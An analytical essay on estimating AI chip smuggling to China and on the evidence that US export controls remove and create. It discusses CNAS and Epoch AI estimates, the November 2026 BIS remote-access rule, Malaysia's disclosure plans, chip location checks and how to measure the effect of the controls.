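In October 2023, CNAS estimated that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. It expected smuggling to grow because China would want AI chips more as AI became more powerful, the gap between legal and banned chips would widen, and the growing number of banned chips worldwide would give smugglers more opportunities. It thought a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

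CNAS was right about the direction. Its later *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That median is above the "tens of thousands" CNAS had thought most plausible, but within its 2023 simulation's range of hundreds to hundreds of thousands, so the wide range turned out to be more useful than the headline estimate.

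This is a weaker test than it seems, because the 2024 figure is another estimate by the same think tank. The alleged smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected are better evidence. They cover about 157,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, or almost 80,000 a year, not counting undetected smuggling. Even if half of the allegations are wrong, smuggling reached tens of thousands of chips a year.

### The missile gap

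American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong in the other direction. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon launched the first two Sputnik satellites. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a special estimate written in response, in which US analysts judged that the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

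A successful test shows that a country can build a missile but is poor evidence of how many it has built, and the US had little other evidence about the Soviet arsenal. According to a paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the agency didn't know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had or would have by 1963. According to the same collection, the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the political crisis but didn't cause it.

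Analysts gained new evidence from satellites after the first successful flight of an American Corona spy satellite in August 1960. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, studied Corona photographs in January 1961 and found none of the large launchers that Soviet ICBMs needed. In September, an official estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, made a "sharp downward revision" in the Soviet force, to 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The same new information strongly supported the existing estimate of medium-range missiles.

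The absence of launchers in the photographs was strong evidence that the Soviet Union had not built a large force. Launchers were too big to hide easily, so the photographs would probably have shown some of them. Failing to find smuggled AI chips is very weak evidence that there are none, because a smuggled server looks like any other and sits indoors.

CNAS proposed a way around this in 2023. BIS would keep a register of exported chips, choose some at random and ask their owners to produce them:

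inspections needed = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(1 − share of chips missing)

If 10,000 chips out of a million had gone missing, each check of a randomly chosen chip would have a 1% chance of finding it missing. After 229 checks that found every chip in place, BIS could be 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 were missing. If some checks did find chips missing, BIS could estimate the total from how often that happened, without guessing a detection rate. Owners would have to report every resale, and the checks would not show how many of the missing chips had ended up in China.

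## How export controls change what can be seen

The chip register that CNAS proposed would exist only because of export controls. Controls have already produced other records, such as licence files and indictments, but they have ended the sales that analysts could count most easily.

### Evidence that controls remove

Analysts could use Nvidia's accounts to estimate H20 sales in China to within about 20%. Analysts lost this source when the US stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Chinese companies still got computing power from smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips, which are all harder to count.

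Smuggled chips are harder to count than legal imports. In ChinaTalk's April 2026 count, the middle estimates for the two are almost the same, but the 90% interval for smuggled chips is more than six times as wide.

Nvidia's accounts still include the revenue from smuggled chips, but as sales to a server maker or a cloud company outside China. Analysts can therefore estimate Nvidia's worldwide sales as well as before, but they can no longer tell how many of the chips ended up in China.

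Analysts are unsure how fast Chinese-made chips are, as well as how many there are. The more Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia, the more estimates of China's total computing power depend on assumptions about chip speed.

### Whether labs understate their computing

A lab that holds banned chips has a reason to hide them. ChinaTalk suspected that labs also understate their GPU-hours, so it multiplied DeepSeek-V3's figure by 1.5, to get 4.18 million. The writer chose 1.5 by judgement rather than measurement. He believes a low figure makes a lab look efficient and seem to need fewer chips, which is useful while US officials are watching.

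The adjustment makes little difference to his national total. Without it, his training pool would shrink from 128,000 H100e to at most about 85,000, and the total of 2.8 million would fall by less than 8%. It matters much more for an estimate of a single lab's training run, which it raises by half.

DeepSeek's paper gives some reason to doubt the adjustment. A run of 4.18 million GPU-hours would take 85 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported, rather than the 57 days implied by its own GPU-hour figure. So DeepSeek would also have had to misstate the number of chips or the length of the run. It had little legal reason to do so, because Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023, and using another thousand would not have broken any rule.

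Labs may be more likely to leave information out than to publish false figures. DePue's fingerprints matched the developers' own statements in all 24 cases where developers had named their chips. In 2024 DeepSeek published GPU-hours for V3, but in 2026 it published none for V4-Flash, which has a Blackwell fingerprint. Export controls may have caused the change, but commercial rivalry could also explain it, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't name the chips behind each model either.

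An analyst who worries about understatement could use a range, such as one to two times the reported hours. Multiplying by a fixed 1.5 raises the estimate without showing that it has become less certain.

### Evidence that controls create

A company that needs an export licence has to tell the government what it wants to ship, how much and to whom. Outsiders learned from a list of such applications, published by the House committee, that suppliers had applied to send 3.4 million chips to China, and which companies some of the chips were for. The committee would have had no such list if the chips had not needed a licence.

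Licence conditions can require further records. A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of H200-class chips to China. To enforce the cap, BIS needs figures for each product's US sales, which Nvidia doesn't regularly disclose. The rule also requires the buyer in China to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use.

Audits and prosecutions add evidence about chips that companies did not report, and they provide much of what outsiders know about the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases.

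### Why enforcement records are a biased sample

Prosecutors need a defendant they can bring to court and evidence they can obtain. Both are easier to get when a seller, bank account or warehouse is in the United States, so cases with American links are probably over-represented. Large cases are also a better use of an investigator's time than small ones.

Suppose smugglers move 100,000 chips through networks with an American seller and 100,000 through networks without one. If investigators find 40% of the first group and 5% of the second, their records will contain 40,000 and 5,000 chips. Someone who took the records as typical would conclude that American sellers handle 89% of the trade, although they handle half. Dividing all 45,000 recorded chips by the 40% detection rate would give a total of 112,500, when the true total is 200,000. (All of these numbers are invented for illustration.)

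The records also change when officials change their priorities. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he said agencies were checking the company and referred questions about a police investigation to another minister. The alleged shipments had already happened, so this change is not evidence of how much smuggling took place.

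A rise in the number of American cases would be just as hard to interpret. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip diversion. If that oversight leads to more charges in 2027, the number of cases per year will rise even if smuggling is falling. Many of those charges would also concern conduct in earlier years, as the Californian case of October 2026 did.

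### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

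1,979 × 8 bits ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for other chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Analysts who obtain figures in TPP will need to convert them carefully. A B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100 but counts as only about 2.5 H100e, because TPP is based on whichever number format gives the highest result, and the B300 is especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e excludes.

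The limit is low. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.45 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, less than 1% of the Nusajaya campus. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new rule therefore covers rentals far too small for an analyst to find in satellite pictures. It also counts the combined capacity of data centres that operate as one system.

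Suppliers must obtain information on the checks a data centre makes on its tenants, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese-controlled tenants above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

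The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. These include the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the destination, and the companies involved and their ultimate parents (National Law Review, 2026). Holland & Knight reports a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

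Under one exemption, computing used only to recommend products or content doesn't need a licence, but the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much TPP it uses. If ByteDance's suppliers claim this exemption in Johor, BIS will learn how much of the computing there is used to choose videos for TikTok, which outsiders can't tell from a building's cooling units. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, so suppliers may hesitate to use it.

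The rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. BIS will therefore get no reports under this rule on how much computing Chinese companies rent in those data centres.

### Rentals before the rule

BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were illegal. An October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says the rule always covered data centres where such a company used more than half of the computing, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

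Many companies had understood the law differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the agency's export regulations. Morrison Foerster calls the new claims "contestable".

If companies report themselves, BIS will get detailed records of past rentals, which outsiders can now only estimate. But a company that reports itself admits to a violation it might have successfully disputed, and Katten advises its clients to talk to a lawyer first. Tenants and landlords also have more reason to keep quiet in public. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented computing relied on tenders, press reports and company disclosures from a time when most people thought the deals were legal. The same method may find fewer deals in 2027 even if Chinese companies rent just as much.

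The 50% test could also distort counts. According to The Vanguard USA, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. If the partners comply, a researcher who counts data centres with mostly Chinese tenants will see fewer, even though Chinese companies could be renting the same total computing across more sites.

### Which records reach the public

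Most of the new evidence goes to the government:

| Record | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | BIS | Totals or lists, if officials or Congress release them |
| Monthly reports | BIS | Nothing so far; the law firms' summaries mention no plan to publish them |
| A data centre's checks on its tenants | The supplier, and BIS if it asks | Normally nothing |
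| Indictments | A court | Usually the full text, once unsealed |
| Comments on the rule | BIS | Usually the full text |

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, so their comments may soon be useful. A data-centre operator that wants a higher limit may explain how much of its business the rule affects. It would have a reason to exaggerate the harm, but outsiders could check its figures against its accounts.

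The monthly reports would help analysts most if BIS published totals by country. Outsiders could then compare the number of chips American companies received in Malaysia with the capacity of their data centres there. The reports would cover only exempt buyers, so BIS would have to add licensed shipments to get a full count.

Results have had little time to appear. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (1 December 2026) and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describe the same 12-million limit and mention no amendment.

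### Malaysia's disclosure plans

Malaysia wants to collect some of this information itself. In November 2026, Johari said data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). He also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 are running.

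The duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, and the government doesn't expect to put its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027. For now, the trade ministry has no details from operators about their Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Straits Times that most operators have confidentiality agreements with clients, and that operators who only provide the building may not know who uses the computers.

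The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If that is right, a form listing only YTL's direct customer would include Speedmatrix but not Alibaba.

Power and chip numbers would be more useful together than alone, because dividing power by the number of chips gives the power per chip. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.45 kilowatts for an H100 and 1.9 for a B300, including other IT equipment. But a site full of B300s running at 75% of capacity would also use about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so it could be mistaken for a busy site full of H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* also cites varying power use as a problem, along with a lack of physical audits. It adds that Johari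 didn't say whether operators would have to provide chip models and serial numbers, which would remove the ambiguity.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. This gives Malaysia a reason to collect good data, but also a reason not to publish evidence that its controls have failed.

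### Checking where a chip is

Chips could also help to prove their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed that exported AI chips should have a way to do this. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

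greatest possible distance = reply time × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore got a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply would prove much less, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

Regular checks like these would have been useful in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia had to search warehouses for the missing chips. But chips in storage couldn't respond, so a missing response would not prove that someone had moved them to China. A location check also can't identify the user, because a chip in Johor gives the same response whether a Malaysian bank or ByteDance is using it.

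### What the lag shows about the controls

Many people judge export controls by how far Chinese models trail American ones. A short lag looks like proof that the controls fail, and a long one like proof that they work. Both inferences leave out a number:

effect of the controls = lag with controls − lag without them

If Chinese models are seven months behind, the effect of export controls depends on how far behind they would have been without them. If the lag would have been three months, the controls added four. If it would have been seven months anyway, the controls added nothing. And if chip scarcity led Chinese labs to find methods they would otherwise have missed, the lag might have been ten months without controls, in which case the policy backfired by shortening it by three.

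Nobody can observe how far China would lag the United States without export controls, and there is no good historical substitute. Epoch AI's average of seven months covers the period since 2023, after the first controls began. Comparing China with other countries doesn't isolate the effect of controls either. European labs can buy the best American chips, yet Epoch AI puts China well ahead of everyone except the United States. Money, talent and the size of the home market must also matter, and any of them could cause a long Chinese lag.

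The best argument that controls work starts from the chips instead of the models. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe, and the very high rent in its disputed contracts, suggest that Chinese labs can't easily buy what they want. The formula used earlier for catching up gives a rough idea of what a shortage costs. For a lab whose compute stays fixed, every doubling of the compute gap adds:

12 × log 2 ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain) months

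Halving a lab's compute delays it by the time training efficiency takes to double, which is 4.6 months if efficiency improves sixfold each year, 7.6 months if it improves threefold, and 3 months if it improves sixteenfold. If controls have doubled the compute gap between a Chinese lab and its American rival, they have probably set the Chinese lab back several months, even if it still looks close behind. The assumed doubling is the weak point of this estimate, because nobody knows how many chips the lab would have bought without controls.

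Supporters can also argue that it is too early to judge. DeepSeek released V3 about 14 months after the US banned sales of the H800s it reported using. Huawei has been using up Taiwanese dies and Korean memory it obtained before the rules tightened. The lag in 2026 therefore partly reflects rules from two or three years ago, including their gaps, and does not test the November rule. This argument needs a time limit, or no result could ever count against the controls. Moonshot's next flagship model might slip to mid-2027, so the effects of the November rule should start to appear by then.

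Opponents of the controls also have a good case. Several leading labs apparently got Blackwells despite the controls, and others rented them legally. DeepSeek developed methods that work well with slow links between chips. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives it more money to improve its products. On this view, the controls delay Chinese labs by a few months now but help China build a chip industry that the US can't restrict later.

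Those gains also need to be compared with what would have happened without the controls. Labs with plenty of chips want to save compute too, and CSIS reports that American companies had already found some of DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek would have found efficient methods useful even with more H100s. China was already trying to make its own chips before October 2022, so the controls can explain only the extra speed of Huawei's progress. That effect could still be large, because Nvidia would have kept many of Huawei's customers without the controls.

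The February 2027 deadline will let analysts compare two groups of labs, which is better evidence than comparing one lag with another. Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips abroad, while some other Chinese labs train mainly at home. If the labs that rent abroad slow down and the others don't, the rule is a likely cause, and a more likely one than stronger American defences against distillation, which affect both groups. But the comparison includes only a handful of labs, and each releases a flagship model once or twice a year, so a single failed training run could produce the same pattern.
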